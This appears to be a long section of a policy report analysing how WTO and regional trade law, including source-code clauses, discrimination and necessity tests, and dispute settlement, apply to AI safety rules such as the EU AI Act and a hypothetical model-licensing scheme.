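The USMCA also has an exception that lets a regulatory body require a company to make source code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The exception covers officials who ask for a model's code because they suspect it contains a hidden backdoor. It probably doesn't cover a law requiring every developer to deposit its code before every release, because the word "specific" would then exclude nothing. The bill's "on request"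 rule falls between these cases, and would be more likely to qualify if officials had to give a reason connected with the particular model.

The exception also mentions only regulators and courts, so a law requiring developers to show their source code to private auditors would have a weaker claim to it. Several current American proposals rely on outside evaluators. Most tests for dangerous abilities only involve prompting the model, which doesn't require source code, so the clauses don't affect them.

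The CPTPP has no equivalent exception. A member that wanted to inspect the source code of a mass-market chatbot would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions and show that the inspection was necessary, for example to protect human life. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom does accommodate regulators who protect public safety online. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an article in the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes a Euractiv report that EU trade officials nonetheless asked for narrower source-code provisions in the AI Act to match that agreement. The agreement therefore influenced the AI Act without anyone bringing a complaint.

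*AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warned against fixing source code clauses too early, since nobody yet knew what effective auditing of complex AI systems would look like or how much developers would have to disclose. Governments have kept adding them, including in the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, where the digital rights group EDRi (2025) singles out the clause as a key issue. Negotiators of the e-commerce agreement among WTO members left source code out because they couldn't agree on it, according to da Fonseca Azevedo.

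A trade agreement benefits only companies from the countries that signed it. The United States has promised Canada not to demand source code as a condition of sale, so it could not demand Cohere's. It made a similar promise to Japan in 2019, but it has no such agreement with France or China.

### Washington's bilateral deals

The United States has concluded ten "agreements on reciprocal trade" since 2025, with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Jordan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. All of them forbid discrimination against American digital services or digitally delivered products, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from CCIA, the technology industry's lobby group. That wording covers both chatbots and downloaded weights, and the protection doesn't depend on a GATS schedule. An American developer could therefore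 have a clearer right to equal treatment in Jordan than a French developer.

The agreements have no independent tribunal. A government that thinks the other side has broken its promise should seek consultations where practicable and can then act under its own law. Under the Bangladesh agreement, the United States may reimpose its earlier tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods. The US government would in effect decide whether a Bangladeshi testing rule discriminated. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

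### AI rules before the WTO's committees

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT Committee in 2021, as document G/TBT/N/EU/850. The draft covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product, as Locks notes. The notification does not necessarily mean the EU accepts that the TBT Agreement covers pure software, because the EU would have had to notify the parts about physical products anyway, and notifying the rest had no downside. China has said that it notified one of its data rules only "to show good will".

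China raised a trade concern about the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. A trade concern is a complaint that one WTO member raises with another in committee, with no judge to rule on it. China initially made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU answered that its definition overlapped with the OECD's, and the final law kept a broad definition. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, concludes that the EU explained its law to others but took little advice from them.

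Lachmann found 47 trade concerns about digital products in the TBT Committee up to the summer of 2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. Nineteen were raised against China, 16 against the EU (14 of them by China) and three against the United States. Some governments used to respond to such complaints by arguing that the TBT Agreement didn't apply. South Korea once argued that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under GATS, and India claimed that its national security aims took its rules outside the agreement, although the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a technical regulation. Lachmann finds that governments have lately stopped making such objections, and the EU didn't make one over the AI Act. This suggests that members are coming to accept the committee as a place to discuss AI, but that practice would not bind a dispute panel.

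Services get less attention. Lachmann counts six digital concerns in the WTO's services council, including some about measures closer to a rule on chatbots. SUFE's repost of a WTO report, *Services meetings focus on LDCs, remittance costs and environmental services classification*, lists India's measures affecting mobile applications among the council's recurring complaints.

Trade concerns rarely force a change. By November 2025, members had raised complaints about China's cybersecurity and encryption laws 26 and 27 times respectively since 2017, and China showed no sign of adapting them. None of the digital concerns had become a formal dispute by then. The committee also has little time for each concern. It discussed 79 at its meeting of 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

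### Rulings that a losing government can block

A company needs its government to bring a WTO case. A panel would rule first, but the losing government can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which lacks the three judges it needs to hear a case. While the appeal is pending, the loser needn't change its rule, and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

Governments had made 25 of these "appeals into the void" by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian. In early 2026, for example, the United States appealed a ruling in China's case against American clean-energy tax credits (EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)). On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States again refused. It argues that the body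 invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)).

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Some evidence supports her. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that she counted 22 new cases, five panel rulings that members adopted without an appeal, and eight disputes that the parties settled themselves over the previous two years. The MPIA, a substitute appeal system, has 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO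 arbitration scheme*. By March 2026 it had decided two appeals.

China and the EU are members of that system, so they could get final rulings on each other's AI rules. Neither could get one against an American licensing law if the United States lost and appealed. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a government that blocks a ruling this way, but most countries are too small to put much pressure on the United States with tariffs.

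Regional trade agreements have their own dispute panels, which still work. In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified maize, which Mexico had defended on health grounds, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. If the United States made Cohere deposit its source code before each release, Canada could take the matter to such a panel, but France could not do the same for Mistral because the EU has no comparable agreement with the United States.

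## How tribunals tell a safety rule from hidden protection

A losing government can sometimes block a WTO ruling, but officials still use the judges' tests when they draft rules, and other governments cite them when they complain.

Judges seldom have proof of what legislators intended, so they compare what a rule does with its stated purpose and look for parts that don't fit. They do this to decide whether the rule discriminates and whether it restricts trade more than necessary. A rule can pass one test and fail the other. No WTO tribunal has ruled on an AI safety law, so guidance comes from disputes over cigarettes, tuna, meat and gambling.

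### Clove and menthol cigarettes

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with any distinctive flavour except tobacco or menthol, to make smoking less attractive to young people. Nearly all the clove cigarettes imported over the previous three years had come from Indonesia. Domestic brands dominated the sale of menthol cigarettes, which had about 26% of the American market. Indonesia complained under the TBT Agreement and won. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012), sets out a discrimination test that later judges built on.

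The judges first considered whether clove and menthol cigarettes are like products. The original panel had found that they are, mainly because both have a flavour that appeals to young people, which was the law's concern. The Appellate Body agreed, but for a different reason. It held that products are like if they compete for the same buyers, and that a rule's purpose matters at this stage only if it affects that competition. Both cigarettes satisfy a nicotine addiction and have a pleasant taste, so enough smokers would accept one in place of the other.

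A tribunal can find that a dangerous product is not "like" a safer one if buyers care about the difference. In the 2001 asbestos case, the Appellate Body refused to treat asbestos fibres as like their safer substitutes, partly because a manufacturer would hardly ignore that asbestos causes cancer. This reasoning is less likely to help a government defend its rules on AI models. Someone who wants help with emails may switch freely between a frontier chatbot and a weaker local one, without caring which could help a terrorist. A tribunal would probably find the two products like, and the government would have to make its safety argument later in the case.

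The judges then asked whether the law had changed the conditions of competition to the disadvantage of imports. It had, since shops could still sell menthol cigarettes but not clove ones. The United States wanted the judges to count menthol cigarettes imported from other countries, which the ban also spared. The judges refused because a national treatment claim compares the complaining country's products with domestic ones. The European Commission would face the same problem if it answered an American claim by pointing to its actions against Chinese companies.

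A rule can burden an importer more than its domestic rivals without breaking WTO law. The Dominican Republic once required cigarette importers and domestic producers to post the same bond to guarantee that they would pay their taxes. An importer of Honduran cigarettes sold less than the two main domestic producers, so the bond cost it more per cigarette. The Appellate Body found no violation, because the difference came from the importer's small market share. By the same logic, if a Brazilian evaluation rule cost every developer $20 million, the EU, which brings WTO cases for France, would have a weak case on Mistral's behalf, even if that took half of Mistral's local revenue and 2% of Google's. It would have a stronger case against a burden that the rule itself places on foreign developers, such as having to repeat tests they had already passed at home.

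The Appellate Body held that even a disadvantage to imports that counts does not violate the TBT Agreement if it stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, meaning a difference in treatment that follows even-handedly from the rule's proper aim. The American law failed this test. It aimed to keep young people away from flavours that hide the harshness of tobacco, but it allowed menthol, which is one of those flavours. The US government argued that a menthol ban would burden hospitals with millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The judges replied that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, and that menthol smokers could have switched to ordinary cigarettes.

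Under the ruling, a government may exempt products to keep down the costs of regulation, as long as the exemption doesn't discriminate. Judges may also consider whether a rule deterred domestic companies from entering the market. A country whose own developer was about to train a model above a licensing threshold could cite those plans as evidence that the rule was even-handed.

The United States neither banned menthol nor allowed clove cigarettes back, and the two governments settled the dispute in 2014.

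### Tuna and calibration to risk

Menthol was an easy case because it had the feature the law targeted. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so a safety rule may reasonably treat them differently. Tribunals developed a method for judging such rules in the dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels, which lasted from 2008 to 2018.

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Mexican boats chased the dolphins and closed a net around both, a practice known as setting on dolphins. The United States denied its dolphin-safe label to tuna caught this way. Mexico could still sell the tuna, but large American grocery chains didn't want it without the label. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled for Mexico because the American rules were strict about this method, but let tuna from other seas carry the label even if other fishing methods had killed dolphins.

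The United States responded by tightening the rules for everyone else. Its first attempt failed in 2015, and an arbitrator allowed Mexico to retaliate with trade measures worth $163 million a year. The WTO accepted a revised rule from 2016. In its final ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that a rule in such a case is even-handed if it is calibrated to risk. Judges first assess the relative risks of the things the rule treats differently, here fishing methods and parts of the ocean, and then check whether the differences in treatment suit those risks.

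Most of the argument was about how to measure risk. The judges relied mainly on harm to dolphins per cast of the net. Mexico wanted them to consider, among other things, how many deaths a dolphin population could withstand, but the judges held that the rule was about harm to individual dolphins. For an AI rule, the equivalent of one cast would be the release of one model, so a government couldn't defend stricter treatment of foreign models by saying that there are more of them. Mexico also argued that tuna from badly regulated seas should count as riskier. The judges rejected this because Mexico hadn't shown that weak regulation led to more harm. A government that wanted extra tests for models from countries with weak AI laws would need evidence that those laws led to more harm.

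Judges examine only the distinctions a rule makes. A government that sets a compute threshold doesn't have to account for each developer's security practices, but it must be able to show that models above the threshold are riskier than models below it.

### Meat labels and wasted records

A rule can also fail because it requires far more information than it uses. A 2009 American rule required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. American slaughterhouses, which bought many live cattle and pigs from Canada and Mexico, had to track each animal's origin. The cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals. The rule didn't require this, but the Appellate Body counted the effect as harm to imports, according to the WTO's case summary, *US – COOL* (2021).

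The United States defended the difference as information for shoppers. The judges found the records required of farmers and processors disproportionate to what shoppers learned. Labels often gave vague or mixed origins, and restaurant meals and processed foods didn't need labels. When the United States revised the rule in 2013, it required more detailed labels, and therefore more records, but kept the exemptions, so more than half of the beef eaten in the country still carried no origin information under the rule. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States again in 2015. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork that December, after arbitrators had approved retaliation worth about $1 billion a year.

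Mavroidis and Saggi (2014), in *What is not so Cool about US–COOL Regulations*, argue that the Appellate Body used a faulty method and could not have reached its first decision in the dispute on the information it had. Their objection matters for AI rules because a tribunal judging whether a rule is proportionate has to estimate the value of the records it requires, and the value of a safety record may become clear only after an accident. A log of a model's unusual answers may look useless for years and then show investigators how an attack began. A government could probably defend requiring such a log more easily than requiring a label. It would have more trouble defending a demand for a model's complete training data if its examiners only tested the model by prompting it.

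### Seal products, and why GATT and GATS work differently

Only the TBT Agreement includes a step for legitimate regulatory distinctions. Under GATT and GATS, judges consider a rule's purpose only after they have found a violation.

In 2014, the Appellate Body confirmed for goods that harm to like imports is enough for a violation of GATT, and that a government's reasons are relevant only to GATT's list of general exceptions. The dispute was over the EU's ban on seal products, which the Appellate Body had found to be outside the TBT Agreement. The EU had banned the products because many Europeans found seal hunting cruel, but it exempted those from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all seal products from Greenland qualified for the exemption, and most from Canada and Norway didn't. The Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that it should ask whether this difference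 had a legitimate reason before finding a violation.

A government that relies on these exceptions must show that its rule serves a listed aim, such as protecting human health or public morals, and usually that the rule is necessary to achieve it. It must then satisfy the opening clause, called the chapeau, which forbids applying the rule in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU's ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the exemption for Inuit hunts violated the chapeau. An Inuit hunt can cause a seal as much pain as a commercial one, and the EU couldn't explain how the exemption followed from its concern about cruelty. EU officials had also done less to help Canadian Inuit qualify than they had done for Greenlanders. The EU kept the ban and rewrote the exemption in 2015.

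GATS follows the same pattern, as a 2016 ruling on Argentina showed. Argentina imposed heavier taxes and other burdens on services from countries that it didn't list as cooperative in sharing tax information. Panama complained, and the panel presumed that services from listed and unlisted countries were "like" because it thought Argentina distinguished them only by origin. The Appellate Body disagreed because the list depended on what a country's tax authority did. Panama therefore had to prove that the services competed, and its case failed. The Appellate Body also held that a rule's purpose is irrelevant to whether treatment is less favourable under GATS.

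The panel had already faulted Argentina's list for treating some countries as cooperative once they began negotiating an agreement to share information, before they had shared any. This made no sense if the aim was to get the information, and the panel held that it violated the chapeau.

| | TBT Agreement | GATT | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When judges consider the rule's purpose | While deciding whether it discriminates | After finding a violation | After finding a violation |
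| Aims that can justify the rule | Any legitimate aim | Those on a fixed list | Those on a fixed list |
| Who has to prove the rule is necessary | The complaining country | The regulating government | The regulating government |
| Must a rule that treats everyone alike be necessary? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

The difference matters most for chatbots, which usually come under GATS alone. If a government harms foreign suppliers in a committed sector, its good reasons count only if it proves its defence.

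### Necessity and the less restrictive alternative

To decide whether a rule is necessary, judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much the rule contributes to that aim, and how much it restricts trade. Then they compare it with the alternatives. Let C be a rule's contribution to its aim and R its restriction of trade. The rule fails if the government could realistically have used an alternative a such that

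C(a) ≥ C(rule) and R(a) < R(rule).

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana 2022), a thesis on AI and WTO law, explains how the burden of proof shifts under GATS. The government must first make a case that its rule is necessary. If the complaining country proposes an alternative, the government has to show why it is inadequate or unavailable. An alternative doesn't count if it exists only in theory or would be prohibitively expensive for the government. The complaining country can't challenge the level of safety the government has chosen. If a country wants almost no risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, the judges ask only whether it could reach that level with less harm to trade.

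The government also doesn't have to quantify the danger, at least under GATT, which lets it describe a health risk in qualitative terms, as Soprana notes. In the 2015 meat ruling, the Appellate Body criticised a panel for declining to compare alternatives because it couldn't tell how serious the consequences would be if the labels failed to inform shoppers. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, but a tribunal couldn't use that as a reason to avoid comparing alternatives.

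Australia's rule on cigarette packs shows how hard it can be to find an adequate alternative. From December 2012 Australia required all packs to be the same drab brown, without logos. Four countries that export tobacco products complained and proposed a higher minimum age for buyers, higher taxes, better advertising campaigns and government approval of each pack design. The panel held in 2018 that none of these was equivalent to plain packs. Australia already taxed cigarettes, banned sales to minors and ran campaigns, and plain packs worked alongside those policies by making cigarettes less appealing. In June 2020 the Appellate Body found errors in the panel's reasoning but upheld the result. The rule survived even though it affected only imports by the time the panel ruled, since Australia had no cigarette factories left.

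A country with no frontier developer could use the same defence. If an exporter suggested replacing the licence with incident reports, the country could answer that it already required them and that they arrive after the harm has happened.

When Antigua challenged American bans on online gambling, the United States defended them on grounds of public morals, citing organised crime, money laundering and gambling by children. The panel thought the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua to find a less restrictive solution. The Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2005, because talks may fail and so can't count as an available alternative. A government therefore doesn't have to try to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement before it adopts an AI testing rule.

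In its dispute with Antigua over a nationwide ban on remote betting, the United States won on necessity but lost on the chapeau, because an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets across state lines by telephone or internet. The government argued that criminal law still forbade this, but it couldn't show that it treated domestic and foreign companies alike. Antigua received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. When Soprana reviewed the cases, no government had yet satisfied the chapeau in a GATS dispute.

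The 2009 ruling on music distribution also covered China's rule that only certain state-owned companies could import books, films and recordings. China said these companies had to screen the content to protect public morals. The judges accepted that aim, but the United States proposed that the government do the screening itself and let any qualified company import. China objected that this would be too expensive and difficult, but it didn't give enough evidence, so it failed to show that its rule was necessary. A government therefore can't justify an import monopoly just by making the monopolist responsible for a safety task.

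### The AI Act's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act requires tests and also bans some uses of AI outright, including systems that manipulate vulnerable people and those that score citizens on their social behaviour. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, *Journal of International Economic Law*, 2024) finds that these bans could conflict with the EU's obligations under both agreements by restricting market access and by discriminating between like AI-powered goods and services. Soprana thinks WTO members need to adapt trade rules to AI or clarify how they apply, and that this is politically difficult.

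The market access problem resembles the gambling case, where the judges treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. Whether it arises depends on each member state's commitments. Soprana's thesis gives the example of AI that assesses students in secondary schools. Italy has fully opened that sector to online supply from abroad, while Finland has promised nothing, so the same EU rule could breach Italy's obligations but not Finland's. GATS doesn't cover services that a government supplies in exercising its authority, so some AI uses, such as real-time facial recognition by the police, fall outside it.

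Discrimination is harder to assess because nobody has settled whether a service that uses AI is like one that doesn't. Suppose a foreign company sells social scores calculated by a model, and a local company sells similar scores compiled by clerks. Buyers may see little difference. If a tribunal found the two services alike and foreign suppliers mostly used AI, a ban on only the AI version could count as less favourable treatment.

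The EU would probably answer that the bans protect public morals. Soprana suggests that the AI ethics principles many governments have published could help prove this, since they overlap a good deal. The EU would then have to show that its exemptions follow from its moral concern, as some seem to. For example, the AI Act bans systems that read employees' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, and detecting a tired pilot is a plausible exception to a rule against intrusive monitoring.

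Soprana finds that a conflict is possible but does not predict that the EU would lose. Soprana also argues that trade law can help shape AI rules. A legislator who had read the seal ruling would write exemptions more carefully.

### An invented licence, one change at a time

Suppose a country requires a licence for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An authority tests each model's safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and grants the licence if the safeguards hold. It decides within 15 days and accepts reports from competent foreign laboratories. All four models above the threshold are foreign. The largest domestic model took 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so it needs no licence. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the foreign models score between 60 and 80 out of 100 and the domestic one scores 20.

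If the models run inside robots, the TBT Agreement applies. The domestic and foreign models are probably "like products", since buyers choose between them, and the licence harms the foreign ones by delaying them. But the harm follows from a difference in risk that the country can document, so the licence should pass the discrimination test. For chatbots, if the country has made GATS commitments on computer services, the same harm would probably violate national treatment. The country would then have to prove that the licence is necessary to protect human life and that it applies the licence fairly. It should succeed, though it bears more of the burden of proof than under the TBT Agreement.

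If the domestic model scored 65 instead of 20, the law's wording would be the same, but the domestic model, like menthol, would have the feature that the licence exists to control. The country would then have to lower the threshold or explain why the domestic model was less risky for some other reason. If the country had no domestic model, the exporters would have to argue about necessity or claim that the country treated some foreign developers better than others.

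If the earlier rule based on a score of 20 also exempted models that support the national language, a tribunal would ask how the exemption reduces the danger of biological weapons, and the country would have no good answer. It could subsidise national-language models instead and still test them.

A record-keeping requirement can make an otherwise acceptable safety rule fail, even if the rule exempts no one. Suppose licensed developers must store every user's prompts for five years, only foreign developers have to pay for the storage, and the authority looks at one prompt in a million. The authority would then use a tiny fraction of the information it demands. This resembles the meat-labelling case. The developers' complaint would be weaker if the authority needed the full store to trace attacks and had already used it for that several times.

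The necessity test works best with figures. Suppose that, out of every 100 models with faulty safeguards, the options would catch the following numbers:

| Option | Faulty models caught | Effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with new tests for every model | 90 | 60-day delay |
| Licence, accepting competent foreign reports | 90 | 15-day delay |
| Monitoring after release | 60 | No delay |
| Ban on all models above the threshold | 100 | No sales |

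The country's actual licence, which accepts foreign reports, survives a challenge that proposes monitoring instead, because monitoring catches 30 fewer faulty models. If the authority started repeating every test, the rule would fail, because accepting the reports catches just as many faulty models with less delay. If new tests in the national language caught three more, the country could justify those tests, but not repeating the English ones. A country that insisted on catching all 100 could try to defend a ban. It would need a very strong reason for accepting no risk from AI while accepting some from, say, chemical plants, though WTO judges let each country choose its own level of protection.

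The TBT Agreement has its own version of these duties for testing procedures, covering non-discrimination, unnecessary obstacles and procedural requirements. Foreign suppliers are entitled to equal access to testing only "in a comparable situation". Russia relied on this phrase when it stopped certifying railway parts from Ukraine, saying that its inspectors wouldn't be safe there. In 2020 the Appellate Body faulted the panel that had accepted this argument for considering the general danger in Ukraine rather than the situation of the particular producers. An AI authority that refused to rely on a foreign laboratory would likewise need reasons specific to that laboratory, not just a poor opinion of its country's government.

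Who does the testing can matter as much as how often it is done. If the authority assigned the tests to a state-owned company that also sold its own chatbot, and allowed only that company to import foreign models, it would repeat China's mistake. If the authority did the testing itself, it would protect the public equally well and could let any company import.

Finally, suppose the country waives its tests for models from countries that share AI incident reports with it. Developers elsewhere would complain that this breaches the most-favoured-nation duty. The waiver has some connection with safety, because the reports may reveal faults that the country's own tests would miss. It would be much harder to defend if the country also exempted an ally that had only promised to share reports, as Argentina did with countries that were still negotiating.

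## Whether the EU AI Act burdens foreign firms by design or by market share

Critics call the EU's AI Act a trade barrier more often than any other AI safety law. Market share alone explains why foreign developers pay most of its cost, so showing that the law burdens them by design requires other evidence, such as a duty that applies only to foreign firms or a threshold set to exempt an EU company.

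### What a model provider owes

Since 2 August 2025 the Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other companies' products. A provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it responsibly. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork. Otherwise the law covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, whether as a download or an online service, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act therefore avoids the WTO's difficulty over whether a model is a good or a service.

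A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*). It may then argue that its model poses no such risk despite the computing power, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk itself. Providers in this tier have to assess and reduce the risks of their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

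The Act does not require a licence, but the European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's source code, weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have when it evaluates the model. The regulation also lets it make the provider switch off logs that would record what the examiners do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

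These powers apply equally to Mistral and Google, though Google has more reason to fear a leak from a European authority. As a partial safeguard, the Commission must consider whether any outside experts it appoints have had contracts with a model provider in the previous twelve months and whether they can keep the material secure.

One duty applies only to foreign providers. They must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Friedl (2025) shows that this is a long-standing practice in EU law, with similar duties in the rules on privacy, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices, which counts against the idea that legislators invented it to hold back American AI. It is still a burden by design, though a light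 one for a large company. South Korea exempts foreign companies below certain revenue and user numbers from a similar duty. The EU rule has no such minimum, so a Canadian start-up with ten European customers needs a representative just as OpenAI does, unless its models are open-source and outside the stricter tier.

### Seven American developers and one European

Nagrath, writing for ITIF in September 2026, gives the fullest statement of the American complaint. Of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and only one is European. These figures come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and a count of the list confirms them.

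The list has limits as legal evidence. The researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies they knew had enough hardware, six of them American. They looked at other developers more briefly, though they also searched international and Chinese leaderboards for strong models. They couldn't rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. Inflection, one of the seven American developers listed, is included because of two models at almost exactly 10²⁵ operations, but the law requires more than that. The list also doesn't record whether a developer offers its model in Europe, and the Act doesn't apply to those that don't.

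American companies still lead, but the same list supports the Act's defenders on whether the EU set the threshold to spare its own company. Mistral's two models are on the list, at no more than about twice the threshold. A legislature trying to protect Mistral would have preferred a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵, which would have put both below the line and left only models from five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and one Chinese company, Zhipu, above it.

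When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, Epoch AI's current list of models above it would have included only American models among those already announced, and Mistral's best model was far below it. Someone reading the deal that month could reasonably have suspected that it targeted American companies. But Mistral Large crossed the threshold in February 2024, before the European Parliament voted, and the threshold did not change.

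France, Germany and Italy had also spent the previous month arguing against binding rules for such models because they wanted to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The three governments evidently thought the rules would hurt European AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use the rules to protect those companies.

The American share of the stricter tier will probably fall. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any fixed threshold will grow by more each year because training is getting cheaper. More developers with modest budgets, some of them European, will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission then used its power to raise the threshold, the benefit to European companies would deserve more suspicion than the original number does. The Commission could respond that the tier is meant for the most advanced models, and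 that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is no longer one of them.

### What the chatbot figures measure

Nagrath also writes that American chatbots have more than 95% of European traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Both numbers come from Statcounter, a web analytics company that counts visits to websites from links in chatbots. They don't measure how much people use chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter and doesn't click on a link isn't counted.

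The worldwide table in Statcounter's *Google Gemini overtakes Perplexity* (2026) covers five American chatbots and DeepSeek. Their shares add up to 100%, so no European chatbot has a share. Grok is also missing because it doesn't pass referral data to websites.

The figure for Chinese chatbots is the weakest. DeepSeek's worldwide share fell from 2.7% in August 2025 to 0.18% in September and 0.01% in October. Chatbots seldom lose nearly all their users in two months, so it is more likely that DeepSeek changed how its links are identified or Statcounter changed how it counts them. Similarweb, which estimates visits to the AI services themselves, gave DeepSeek 3.2% of worldwide traffic in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Statcounter's figure for that month was 0.01%, about 300 times lower. Similarweb includes users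 in China, so DeepSeek's European share may be smaller than 3.2%, but 0.03% looks far too low. Nagrath's own article cites a German survey in which 2% of companies that use AI use DeepSeek. Neither Statcounter nor Similarweb counts European firms that run downloaded Chinese weights on their own servers.

The evidence for the American share is much stronger. Similarweb's figures for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude add up to 92.8% of worldwide traffic. In the EU, Mistral accounts for 0.24% of the website visits that come from AI tools, according to *The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant for search* by SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software.

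Nagrath uses the Chinese figure to argue that Chinese companies face no comparable burden and can spend the difference on catching up with the United States. This doesn't follow even if the figure is right, because the Act's duties depend on the model and on whether the provider offers it in Europe, not on the number of users. A Chinese developer that offers a model above the threshold in Europe has to write the same documents and run the same evaluations as OpenAI, with far fewer European customers to pay for them. It saves money only by staying out of the European market, which American companies are also free to do.

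### Three per cent and seven per cent

The complaint about fines is partly right. The Act caps fines at a share of worldwide turnover, and Nagrath gives the highest cap, 7%, while noting that lower caps apply to less serious violations. The 7% cap (or €35 million, if higher) applies to banned practices such as social scoring. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the cap is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% cap applies to the providers who make up most of Nagrath's case, unless they also offer a banned system.

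Microsoft, Nagrath's example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year.

| Breach | Ceiling | Largest fine for Microsoft | Compared with its yearly AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 7% | $19.7 billion | 1.5 times as much |
| Model provider's duties | 3% | $8.5 billion | about two-thirds |

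A weaker version of Nagrath's point still holds. Microsoft earns only part of its AI revenue in Europe. If that part were a quarter, or $3.25 billion, even the lower ceiling on fines would be about 2.6 times that amount. The law requires fines to be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

A fine ceiling based on turnover is hardest on companies with large businesses outside AI, not all of which are American. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Epoch AI's 12 developers, and the ceiling on its fine could count everything it earns in China. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so the complaint that unrelated revenue inflates the fine hardly applies to the two companies the Commission is now looking at.

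Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €100 million in turnover could in theory owe €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Elsewhere in the Act, smaller companies face whichever ceiling is lower, but Article 101 has no such relief. A European start-up that trains its own model therefore risks a larger fine relative to its turnover than Microsoft does.

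The rest of Nagrath's case concerns high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or policing. Nagrath mentions the American company Palantir's police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and an industry report that lists 20 key players in European healthcare AI, 65% of them headquartered in the United States. That figure doesn't measure market share, however, and the list includes Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, which mainly sell the chips and computing that other companies' systems run on. Nvidia and Amazon have the duties of a high-risk provider only for their own systems.

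### Who wrote the code and who writes the standards

The general duties leave details open, such as how thoroughly a developer should test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and whoever fills in those details could easily favour some firms. For general-purpose models, the details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also sits on the scientific panel advising the Commission on the Act. About a thousand people and organisations took part, and the model providers, most of them foreign, had their own workshops with the drafters. This process would have made it hard for a European company to shape the code to its own advantage.

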